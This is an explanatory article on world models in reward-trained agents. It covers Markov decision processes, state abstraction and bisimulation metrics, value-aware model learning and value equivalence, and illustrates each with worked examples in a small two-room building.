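# Reward-shaped and faithful world models: what agents trained by reward represent, and what can be learned of their beliefs

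## What is a world model, and what would make one faithful?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever part of an agent predicts how its environment will respond to actions. A chess program that works out the position after each candidate move has one, and so does a robot that predicts where a cup will end up if its arm pushes it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more of it. Such an agent needs to distinguish two situations only when the difference affects its reward, so its world model may be wrong about everything else or omit it. This matters to anyone who wants to use the agent's predictions for something else or find out what the agent believes.

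In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that living organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990–91 turned this idea into an algorithm that combines real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces this history and reports that researchers still have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term is used for predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a model of the world. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how its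 generated frames look, and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that both can report strong progress even though their results can't be compared.

### States, actions and return

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards, a transition kernel and a discount. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state s'. The transition kernel, P(s'|s,a), gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about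 the past that affects the future.

In a small example, an agent starts in state S and can go left to room A or right to room B. Any action in either room leads to the exit, G. Reaching G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The kernel is deterministic, with P(A|S,left) = 1, P(B|S,right) = 1, and P(G|A,a) = P(G|B,a) = 1 for every action a.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go left" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. The return is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent collects from some moment on. If the rewards after time t are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the return is

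$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 the agent's objective covers only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count for nearly as much as near ones. In the two-room building γ is 0.9.

### Values and the Bellman operator

The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Rooms A and B each have value 1, because the next step from either room earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The exit, G, has value 0 because no reward follows it. From S, the agent receives nothing on the first step and 1 on the second, which the discount reduces to a value of 0.9. These values are the same under every policy, because the agent's choice at S only affects which room it crosses, and its choices in the rooms have no effect.

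The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. At S, "left" and "right" both have a Q-value of 0.9, and every action in either room has a Q-value of 1.

Reading values off a four-state building is easy. In larger problems, algorithms get at them through the Bellman operator, a one-step update that turns a guess at the value function into expected reward plus discounted next value. For a policy π and a guess v,

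$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

where r(s,a,s') is the reward for that step. Start with the guess that every state is worth 0. One application of the operator gives both rooms their value of 1, because the reward at the exit is one step away, and leaves S at 0. A second application gives S its 0.9. A third changes nothing. This is general: from any starting guess, repeated application converges to the policy's true value function, the one function that the operator leaves unchanged.

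The trouble with world models arises because the kernel enters the formula only as weights on rewards and next values. If two possible next states, such as rooms A and B, have the same value and the transitions into them give the same reward, moving probability from one to the other doesn't change the sum.

### Explicit and implicit models

Some agents, called model-based, have a component that makes predictions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent learns approximations to the reward rule and the kernel and uses them in the Bellman operator in place of the real ones, which it does not know. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls such a model explicit because one can query it directly. Given S and "left", it returns a predicted next state, and it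 can also string predictions together into an imagined future. The designers either supplied the model or built the module that learns it, so they know where it is.

A model-free agent has no such component. It learns a policy, values, or both directly from experience. Suppose it keeps a table of Q-values and has already learned that actions in the rooms are worth 1. It goes left from S, reaches A and receives no reward. The standard update moves its entry for "left" towards 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The update would have been the same if the agent had reached B, because the only information it uses about the room is the value 1. The entry therefore doesn't record which room the agent reached.

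One argument for building agents without an explicit world model is Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so an agent in constant contact with its surroundings does not need an internal copy. Another is that accurate models of real systems are hard to learn. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported Brooks's view, but they also point to mounting evidence that such agents learn world models anyway. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes the same view of the evidence. A model learned this way is implicit, meaning that its information is in the agent's policy, values or internal activity rather than in a separate component.

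Researchers disagree about what it takes for an agent to contain an implicit model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its internal activity onto a simplified picture of the world. This generalises probing, which trains a small predictor to test whether a variable can be read from a network's activity. Accurate behaviour alone is not enough for them. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game.

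Richens and colleagues work from behaviour. If an algorithm can compute the environment's transition probabilities from an agent's policy alone, then the policy contains that information, however the agent works internally. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, work from values. They look for a transition kernel that makes an agent's Q-values consistent with the Bellman equation, and they regard any such kernel as "(one possible) subjective belief" of the agent. The qualifier "possible" matters because several kernels may be consistent with the same Q-values. The agent also may not use the kernel that an outsider calculates from them. A broad definition of "world model" counts both kinds of evidence, which is convenient but leaves open whether the model helps produce the agent's behaviour.

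These definitions also differ in whether they require prediction. Li and colleagues ask only that a network represent the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to future work, whereas Richens and colleagues require a prediction of what comes next. In the two-room building, an agent could meet the first definition but not the second. When it is in room A, it might carry a clear internal sign of being there, which a probe would detect, even if nothing in the agent at S connects "left" with A. The probe's success would show that the agent can tell the rooms apart once it is in them, but not that it has the building's layout right.

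### Faithful models

A world model is faithful if its predictions match the environment's true transition probabilities for every state and action. Real models are approximate, so a practical definition allows some error. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation whose error on each transition probability stays below some bound ε. The model gets closer to faithful as ε shrinks towards 0.

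Another agent at S has a model that swaps the rooms, so that "left" leads to B and "right" leads to A. The true probability of reaching A after "left" is 1, and the model puts it at 0, which is the largest possible error in a probability. Yet the model gives the right value for every state and the right Q-value for every action. An agent that plans with it collects the full return and cannot discover the mistake from further reward in this building. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent when they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. The true layout and the swapped one are value equivalent for the values of the two-room task.

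Reward does rule out some models. A model in which "left" led straight to the exit would predict a return of 1 for that action, which is too high. A model in which "left" led back to S would predict 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low. So the model has to be accurate only where the return depends on it.

That freedom allows two kinds of fault. The swapped model is wrong because it makes a definite prediction that is false. A model that merged A and B into a single state, "a room", would be incomplete. Its predictions would all be true, but they would not specify which room comes next. Neither fault reduces the agent's reward.

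The same can also hold in environments larger than the building. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a deterministic maze with one rewarded goal, where the best achievable value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal. The Q-values then encode whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal, but if several states are at the same distance, you can't tell from the Q-values which of them the action leads to.

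Every model leaves things out, so it may seem unfair to hold any of this against one. Zhu gives the example of a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures only what matters to the weather forecast. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* allows for such omissions in its stated goal, a "sufficiently faithful internal simulator" of whatever is relevant to decisions. Even strict faithfulness depends on the choice of states. If the states of the building do not record the colour of the walls, a model can leave it out and still be perfectly faithful.

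But relevance depends on the decision being made, and the reward determines which decisions count during training. An agent with the values above does not need to know which room it will pass through. A person might want to know, perhaps because somebody has just washed the floor in room B or is asleep there. The question has a true answer, and the states of the building are detailed enough to express it, but training with this reward gave the agent no reason to get it right.

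### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims about reward-trained agents each need their own evidence: that they have world models, that those models are false, and that nobody can discover what the models represent.

The example of the swapped rooms proves mathematically that reward permits an unfaithful model in this building, since an agent can plan with a false layout and still collect the highest return available. The proof does not establish whether any agent trained in practice has such a model.

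Even where the mathematics permits an unfaithful model, training may not produce one. If the designers give the agent an explicit model and train it to predict the next state, the training data will show that going left always leads to A. The model can then learn the layout even though the layout doesn't affect the reward. A model-free network might also retain the difference between the rooms, because its parameters are shared across many states and training on reward doesn't necessarily remove information the network doesn't need. What agents retain depends on the training method, the network and the data, and can be determined only by experiment.

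The claim that the agent's beliefs cannot be recovered depends on what information the observer has. In the theory of agents that see only part of their surroundings, "belief" means the agent's probabilities over which state it is in now. The two-room agent sees its state fully, so here "belief" means what it expects its actions to lead to. If the agent has the swapped layout in an explicit model, its belief is false but easy to recover, because querying the model with S and "left" returns B. A model-free agent's belief may be accurate but hard to recover. Its Q-values at S are both 0.9, so an observer cannot tell from them which room it expects each action to lead to, even if an accurate record of the layout exists elsewhere in the network. An observer who can fit probes to the network's internal activity, or train the agent on further goals and examine the new values, has more evidence.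 An agent that keeps only a table of Q-values has no expectation about rooms, so an observer who concludes that it has none is correct.

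## Which differences between states can be ignored without losing reward?

In the two-room building, an agent that merges rooms A and B into "a room" still collects the full return. A map that merges states like this is called a state abstraction. Researchers developed the theory of state abstraction mainly to reduce the computation needed for planning, which grows with the number of states. The number of states in turn grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of a robot that moves objects around, where each extra object multiplies the arrangements the robot must consider. The robot has fewer arrangements to consider if it can ignore some of the differences between them. If we know which differences are safe to ignore, we also know which facts about the world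 an agent can lack and still act optimally.

An abstraction turns the original problem into a smaller one. If A and B become one state, the reward and transition probabilities for each action there are weighted averages of those in A and B. A planner works out the best policy for the smaller problem, and the agent follows it in the real building, taking the same action in all the states that the abstraction merged together. The abstraction is safe if that policy is also optimal in the real building.

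### Five ways to merge states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of abstraction, which differ in what merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the five and their guarantees. The table lists them from the finest, which merges the fewest states, to the coarsest. The last column refers to Q-learning, the model-free way of updating Q-values described earlier.

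| Abstraction | What merged states share | What merging can lose | Does planning give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards, and transition probabilities into each merged group | Which of several equivalent states the agent is in | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | Q-values under every policy | When rewards arrive | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Q-values under an optimal policy | Values under worse policies | Yes | Yes |
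| $a^*$-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | Values of the other actions | Yes | Yes, but the Q-values may never settle |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | An optimal action | How much a state is worth | Not always | Not always |

Model-irrelevance is another name for bisimulation, which has its own subsection below. $Q^\pi$-irrelevance can discard information about when a reward arrives. Suppose the building also has a room C, where every action gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to the exit. Every action in C or S then has a Q-value of 0.9 under every policy, although the reward from S comes a step later. $Q^\pi$-irrelevance therefore allows the agent to merge the two rooms, but an agent that merges them cannot tell whether its next step will bring a reward. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) places properly value-equivalent models, which give each chosen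 policy its true value function, at the $Q^\pi$-irrelevance level of the hierarchy.

$Q^*$-irrelevance also discards information about what would happen if the agent behaved badly. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with two levers. Both open the exit, but only one gives a reward of 1, and the other gives nothing. If the agent always pulls the rewarding lever, the corridor is worth 0.9, the same as S, so the two can be merged. If the agent pulled levers at random, the corridor would be worth 0.45, while S would still be worth 0.9.

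With $a^*$-irrelevance, the agent also loses information about how bad a mistake would be. For example, "left" may be the best action in two states and worth 1 in both, while "right" is worth 0.8 in one and −100 in the other. Planning still works after the states are merged, because the merged value of "right" is an average of numbers below 1 and so stays below 1. In Q-learning, the estimate for "right" depends on how often the agent visits each state, and those frequencies change as its policy changes. Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates may therefore fail to converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed during learning, but that choosing the action with the highest estimate is optimal either way.

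Merging states that share an optimal action can still lose reward. Suppose the rewards in the building change so that leaving A gives 1, leaving B gives nothing, and stepping right from S gives 0.1. Inside either room all actions are equally good, so the rooms share an optimal action and $\pi^*$-irrelevance allows the merger. With equal weights, leaving the merged room gives 0.5. "Left" from S then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and "right" appears to be worth 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The planner therefore sends the agent right, where it collects 0.1 instead of the 0.9 available on the left. To choose well at S, the agent needs to know what each room is worth, even though it doesn't need to tell them apart once inside.

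Walsh and colleagues show the same failure in a small grid world. Each state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, at a cost that depends on the current colour, and another changes the counter at a fixed cost. $Q^*$-irrelevance keeps X, Y and the colour, because the colour affects the Q-value of the action that changes it. $a^*$-irrelevance keeps only X and Y. $\pi^*$-irrelevance keeps only X, and planning with X alone produces a suboptimal policy. Of the five kinds, $a^*$-irrelevance is the coarsest that guarantees optimal planning.

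### Bisimulation

Bisimulation comes from the study of concurrent processes in computer science. Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to Markov decision processes in 2003, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) recount in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004. Two states s and t are bisimilar if some way of dividing all the states into groups puts them in the same group and satisfies two conditions for any two states in a group. For every action a and every group K,

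$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{u \in K} P(u|s,a) = \sum_{u \in K} P(u|t,a).$$

So each action must give the same immediate reward in both states and have the same probability of leading to each group, though the probabilities of reaching particular states within a group can differ.

The definition is circular, since checking the second condition requires already having the groups. Givan, Dean and Greig's algorithm avoids this by starting with all the states in one group and splitting it as often as necessary. In the original building with room C added, we can treat the exit G as a state where every action gives zero reward and the agent stays put. Splitting by reward alone gives {A, B}, with reward 1, {C}, with reward 0.9, and {S, G}, with reward 0. The next pass separates S from G, because S leads into {A, B} and G leads back to itself. No further splits are needed, so A and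 B are bisimilar, and no other two states are.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* that bisimilar states produce the same rewards with the same probabilities for any sequence of actions. A model that groups bisimilar states together can therefore predict how much reward any plan will bring and when, but not which room the agent will walk through.

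The claim that bisimulation preserves values "under every policy", and with it the hierarchy in the table, holds as stated only for policies that act alike in merged states. Suppose two rooms have the same pair of levers, so that they are bisimilar, and a policy pulls the lever that gives reward in one room and the useless lever in the other. The rooms then have different values under that policy. Optimal planning is unaffected, because whatever works best in one room also works best in the other.

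### A distance between states

Exact bisimulation is fragile. If one state leads to a reward with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.501, they are not bisimilar, although their values are almost the same. Ferns and colleagues point out that transition probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates, so exact matches are rare. They replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that grows smoothly as rewards and probabilities move apart. In the form that Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) use in *MICo*, the distance between states x and y satisfies

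$$d(x,y) = \max_a \Big[\, |r(x,a) - r(y,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot|x,a),\, P(\cdot|y,a)\big) \Big].$$

W_d is the Kantorovich, or Wasserstein, distance between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, W_d is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand from state u to state v takes d(u,v) units of work. Because W_d depends on d, d appears on both sides of the equation. As with the Bellman operator, one can solve for d by setting every distance to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

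Rooms A and B come out at distance 0. For C and S, the first application compares only immediate rewards, and gives a distance of 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. It also gives a distance of 1 between the exit and either of rooms A and B, because leaving those rooms pays 1 and staying at the exit pays nothing. The second application takes in the next states. C leads to the exit and S leads to A or B, which are at distance 1 from the exit, so

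$$d(C,S) = 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8.$$

A third application changes nothing. C and S have exactly the same value, 0.9, and yet the distance between them is twice that value.

Ferns and colleagues proved a bound on differences in optimal value, which in this form reads

$$|V^*(x) - V^*(y)| \le d(x,y),$$

where V* is the value function of an optimal policy. States at distance 0 must have the same optimal value, but states with the same optimal value can be far apart. The gap between C and S comes entirely from timing. A reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 on the next step cancel out in the value but not in the distance, which adds up the differences without letting them offset each other. (The 2004 paper gives rewards a weight of 1 − γ, so the same calculation yields 0.18 there, and the bound changes by the same factor of ten.)

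So even a notion of similarity based entirely on one reward retains more about the environment than the value function requires. The extra information is useful if the discount changes. If γ were 0.5, S would be worth 0.5 and C would still be worth 0.9, but an agent that had merged them could not prefer C. Bisimulation doesn't depend on the discount, so its groups stay the same.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

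Most abstractions used in practice would have to merge states that are only roughly similar. Abel and colleagues worked out how much return this can cost. In their version of $Q^*$-irrelevance, states can merge if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for each action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from any starting state is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the proof, averaging over merged states introduces an error of at most ε at each future step, and with discounting these errors add up to at most ε/(1−γ) in any Q-value. The planner may overrate one action and underrate the best action by that much each, so its choice can be worse than the best by up to 2ε/(1−γ). The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses adds another factor of 1/(1−γ).

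When states merge because their rewards and their transition probabilities into each group differ by at most ε, which is the approximate counterpart of bisimulation, the bound is much looser:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1 + \gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where |S| is the number of states. A small error in the probability of entering each group can add up over many groups, so the bound grows with the size of the problem. With γ at 0.95, the discount in their experiments, no policy can earn more than 20. The bound for Q-values reaches 20, and so guarantees nothing, once ε is 0.025. For transitions and rewards in a problem with 100 states, it becomes empty at an ε of about 0.000013. These are worst cases, and actual losses can be far smaller.

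In the experiments, Abel and colleagues first solved each problem completely and then merged states with similar Q-values. Doing it in this order saves no computation, but it shows how much merging is possible. The clearest case is Upworld, a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide where the agent earns reward only by reaching the top. All the cells in a row have the same Q-values, so the 40 states reduce to 10 with no loss of reward, and a wider grid would still reduce to 10. An agent that plans with the reduced version always goes up and does not represent which column it is in.

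How much an agent can ignore without losing reward depends heavily on the task. In Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers passengers, some states could also be merged without loss, but performance fell sharply beyond an ε of about 0.025. The researchers attribute this to the task's single goal, since the agent gets no reward once the merged states lack the information needed to reach it. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical Q-values, so exact abstraction merged none. As ε increased, the number of states and the return both fell gradually.

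### Teaching a network to ignore distractions

The calculations above require the rewards and transition probabilities. An agent that learns from camera images has neither, so it has to learn from experience which parts of an image matter. One common approach trains a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, from which a second network can reconstruct the image. Zhang and colleagues object that such a code has to record every cloud and building in view so that the second network can reproduce them, and that this irrelevant detail can hinder the part of the agent that learns to act.

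Their alternative, Deep Bisimulation for Control, trains the network that produces the codes, the encoder, to arrange them by bisimulation distance. It takes pairs of images from the agent's experience and adjusts the encoder to minimise

$$\Big( \|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i, \hat P_j) \Big)^2.$$

Here z_i and z_j are the codes for the two images, and r_i and r_j are the rewards that followed them. The first term is the distance between the codes, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. P̂_i and P̂_j are the probability distributions over the next code that a separate network predicts for each image, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian. If two images look different but lead to the same rewards and similar futures, training moves their codes closer together. The method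 uses the actions the agent took instead of the maximum over all possible actions, so the distance it learns reflects the agent's current policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on simulated control tasks with the plain backgrounds replaced by moving shapes or natural videos. They also trained an agent to drive on a highway in the CARLA simulator from a first-person view with trees, clouds, shadows and changing weather. They report that their agents handled the distractions substantially better than agents trained to reconstruct images, and better than agents trained with contrastive losses, which teach a network to match related images and separate unrelated ones. They also report that the driving agent's encoder became insensitive to clouds, weather and time of day.

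Later work was less favourable. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) identifies an error in the implementation. The Wasserstein term should weight each movement of probability by the bisimulation distance, but the code uses Euclidean distance. The paper links this error to Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 finding that the method performs poorly with distractors unlike those in training. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) corrects for estimation bias and compares bisimulation with data augmentation, a simpler technique that trains on altered copies of the agent's images. Adding bisimulation improved results in some environments, made no difference in others and harmed none. The paper does not establish why some environments benefited.

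Castro and colleagues had more basic complaints about the metric. It is expensive, with a practical cost that grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of states. Estimates from sampled transitions are generally biased. And the bound on optimal values need not hold for other policies, which matters because an agent follows many suboptimal policies while it learns. Their replacement, MICo, fixes a policy π and defines

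$$U^\pi(x,y) = |r^\pi_x - r^\pi_y| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,U^\pi(x',y')\,\big],$$

where r^π_x is the average reward that the policy earns on its next step from x, and x' and y' are next states drawn independently from x and from y. No search for the cheapest way to move probability is necessary, so the cost falls to about the fourth power of the number of states, and an agent can estimate the distance from samples much as it estimates values. The difference between two states' values under π is never greater than their MICo distance. C and S are still 1.8 apart.

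The drawback of MICo is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a room with a reward of 1 or a room with no reward. Two independent draws land in different rooms half the time, so with γ at 0.9 the state's distance from itself is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A distance of 0 therefore can't be the test for merging states. Castro and colleagues use MICo to shape a network's representation during training. They report that it improved several value-based agents on Atari games, and that on simulated control tasks it improved both a standard algorithm and Deep Bisimulation for Control.

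These methods are evidence that a network can learn to organise its codes by reward when its designers add a training objective for that purpose. They don't show whether training on reward alone would have the same effect. A high return against a moving background also doesn't prove that the encoder has discarded the background.

### A new reward can undo the merger

Bisimulation depends on the reward function as well as the transitions. Rooms A and B are bisimilar because leaving either gives a reward of 1. If leaving B gave no reward, the distance between them would be 1, and the choice between left and right at S would determine whether the agent got any reward. An agent that had represented both rooms only as "a room" would have to learn the layout from new experience. Similarly, a driving agent whose codes omit the weather would need to encode it if a new reward penalised speeding in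 the rain.

If no state gives any reward, all states are bisimilar and the whole environment can be merged into a single state, however complicated its transitions. Ferns and colleagues show this with four states that are all bisimilar until one of them is given even a slightly positive reward. If every state gives a different reward, no two states are bisimilar, so none can be merged.

An abstraction meant for several tasks has to keep whatever is needed for any one of them. To transfer an abstraction to a new task, Walsh and colleagues keep every feature that mattered in at least one solved task. They warn that this may still fail if the set of solved tasks is small or the new task is unusual. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* describes abstractions with statistical guarantees over a distribution of tasks. In the building, A and B can't be merged if even one task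 rewards them differently.

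## How many wrong models predict value correctly?

The theory of value equivalence describes the mistake of an agent with the swapped layout. State abstraction doesn't, because the agent still distinguishes room A from room B. Value equivalence takes the states as given and characterises the transition kernels that would let a planner do as well as it would with the true one. The two-room building has infinitely many such kernels.

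### Training a model on values

The usual way to train an explicit model is maximum likelihood. The training procedure adjusts the model until it gives the highest possible probability to the transitions that the agent observed. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this "an overkill", because it takes no account of the decision problem or of the algorithm that will use the model. Their alternative, value-aware model learning, penalises a wrong prediction only if it changes the expected value of the next state. For one function v, the penalty at state s and action a is

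$$\Big|\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s') - \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big|^2,$$

where P̂ is the model's kernel.

Suppose the agent goes left and reaches A, but the model predicted B. Maximum likelihood penalises the prediction because A and B are different states. The value-aware penalty is zero because both rooms are worth 1. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws this contrast for any two states of equal value. The value-aware penalty can also be the larger one. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, PAIR Lab's summary of its own work, points out that where value changes steeply, a tiny error in the predicted state can make the predicted value very wrong. For example, a model of a robot at the edge of a table needs to be accurate to the centimetre about the edge but can be less precise about the middle.

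The value function that matters most for learning the model is the optimal one, but the agent needs a model to find it. According to Grimm and colleagues, Farahmand and colleagues chose a set of candidate functions and minimised the worst error over the set. A later version learns the model iteratively. The 2017 paper proves a bound on the error that depends on the number of samples, the complexity of the space of models and how well the best model in that space performs. Its experiment compares the method with maximum likelihood on one simple problem.

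### Each new function rules out some models

Farahmand and colleagues studied how to make the penalty small. Grimm and colleagues asked which models make it zero. Choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, where a function is any assignment of a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

$$T_\pi v = \tilde T_\pi v \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V,$$

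where T_π and T̃_π are the Bellman operators that the two models produce for policy π.

The building's true value function is 0.9 at S, 1 in each room and 0 at the exit G. To match these values, a model that already has the right expected reward for each state and action must have an expected next value of 0 after any action in a room. Only the exit has value 0, so the model must move the agent there. For the same reason, it must keep an agent at the exit where it is. From S, the expected next value must be 1, and only rooms A and B have that value, so the model must move the agent to one of them. If p is the probability of reaching A after "left" and q is the probability of reaching A after "right", p and q can each take any value from 0 to 1. The true layout has p = 1 and q = 0, and the swapped layout has p = 0 and q = 1. A model in which each action leads to either room with equal probability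 also matches the true values.

If we add a second function, w, which is 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else, only the true model is left. With w, the Bellman update at S for "always go left" is 0.9p. The true value is 0.9, so p must be 1. For "always go right", the update is 0.9q and the true value is 0, so q must be 0.

In general, each policy or function added to Π or 𝒱 adds equations that a model must satisfy, so the class of equivalent models either shrinks or stays the same. Grimm and colleagues prove that if Π and 𝒱 contain every policy and every function, only the true model can qualify. In that case, an agent whose network is too small to represent the true model can't represent any model that qualifies.

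This doesn't require checking every policy and function. The Bellman operator averages over actions, so a model that agrees with the environment for "always left" and "always right" also agrees for every mixture of the two. One policy for each action is therefore enough. Likewise, if the model's rewards are right, agreement on a set of functions extends to all their weighted sums. A new function therefore adds information only if it is linearly independent of the earlier ones, meaning that it isn't a weighted sum of them.

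Grimm and colleagues use this to measure how fast the class shrinks. They track its dimension, the number of quantities in the kernel that can still vary independently. A kernel has one row of probabilities for each pair of state and action, and each row has |S| entries that sum to 1. Without constraints, each of the |S||A| rows has |S| − 1 free numbers. The building has four states and two actions, so its kernel has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 free numbers.

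Take m policies that are independent in every state and k independent functions. The dimension of the class is then at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big).$$

The kernel has |S|²|A| entries. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation per state, so mk pairings subtract mk|S| from that total. In the building, with m = 2, the bound is 24 for one function, 16 for two, 8 for three and 0 for four. With only the policy "always left", the bound never reaches 0, because the equations don't constrain what "right" does, whichever functions are used.

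With one function, the bound is still 24, the number we started with, because it doesn't use the fact that probabilities sum to 1. A function with the same value in every state does leave the dimension at 24, since every model gets the average of a constant right. Any other first function brings the dimension down to 16 or less. The building's value function brings it down to 2, the numbers p and q, because probabilities also can't be negative and the exit is the only state worth 0. So the bound is an upper limit on how much can remain undetermined, and the true figure in a particular environment may be far lower.

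### Models that are too small to be right

Grimm and colleagues see this leeway as an advantage. An agent with a small network can't model everything, so it should use its capacity to model whatever affects value. Their appendix illustrates this with a three-state example. An agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters state 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions a and b, and the best policy is to choose whichever is more likely to keep it there.

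The model can't represent the true probabilities, because its design forces it to give states 1 and 3 the same probability. The table shows what the two training methods produce when value equivalence uses every policy and the function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere.

| Predicted from state 1 | a: to 1 | a: to 2 | a: to 3 | b: to 1 | b: to 2 | b: to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
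| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Action a is better, with a 0.6 chance of staying in state 1 against 0.4 for b. The maximum-likelihood model puts the chance for a at 0.3, so an agent planning with it picks b. The value-equivalent model puts it at 0.5, so an agent planning with it picks a. But the value-equivalent model describes the world less accurately. For action a, it gives probability 0 to an outcome that happens 40% of the time and 0.5 to one that never happens. Its errors for that action add up to 1.0, against 0.6 for the maximum-likelihood model.

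The paper's experiments make the same comparison on three standard problems. In Four Rooms, the agent walks through a grid of 68 cells to a rewarded corner; in Catch, it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball; and in Cart-pole, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. A random policy collected a million transitions. The researchers trained one model on them by maximum likelihood (for Cart-pole, by squared error in the predicted next state) and another by value equivalence. They then used each model to compute a policy and measured how well that policy did in the real environment.

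They limited the models' capacity by restricting the rank of their transition matrices. In a model of rank 20, every prediction must pass through 20 intermediate categories, however many states there are. They also varied the set of functions. One version used the value functions of randomly generated policies. Another used functions the agent itself could represent, such as groupings of states or small random neural networks.

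Across 30 runs per setting, the value-equivalent models led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood ones, and the advantage was greatest where capacity was most limited. This is good evidence that a small model does better when it specialises. But the first version used exact value functions calculated from the real environment, which aren't available to an agent in training, and two of the three problems have at most 250 states. The experiments also compare only the reward that the resulting policies earned, not the transition errors of the learned models.

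### Proper value equivalence

The function w singled out the true layout, but it has nothing to do with the task, and no policy in the building has w as its value function. A model used only to evaluate policies therefore doesn't need to be tested on w.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, reach this conclusion by applying the Bellman operator repeatedly. Two models are order-k equivalent if k applications give the same result for the chosen policies and functions, even if the results differ along the way. As k grows, the starting function matters less and less, because repeated application leads to the policy's value function from anywhere. In the limit only one requirement is left,

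$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,$$

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model and v_π its value function in the environment. This is proper value equivalence.

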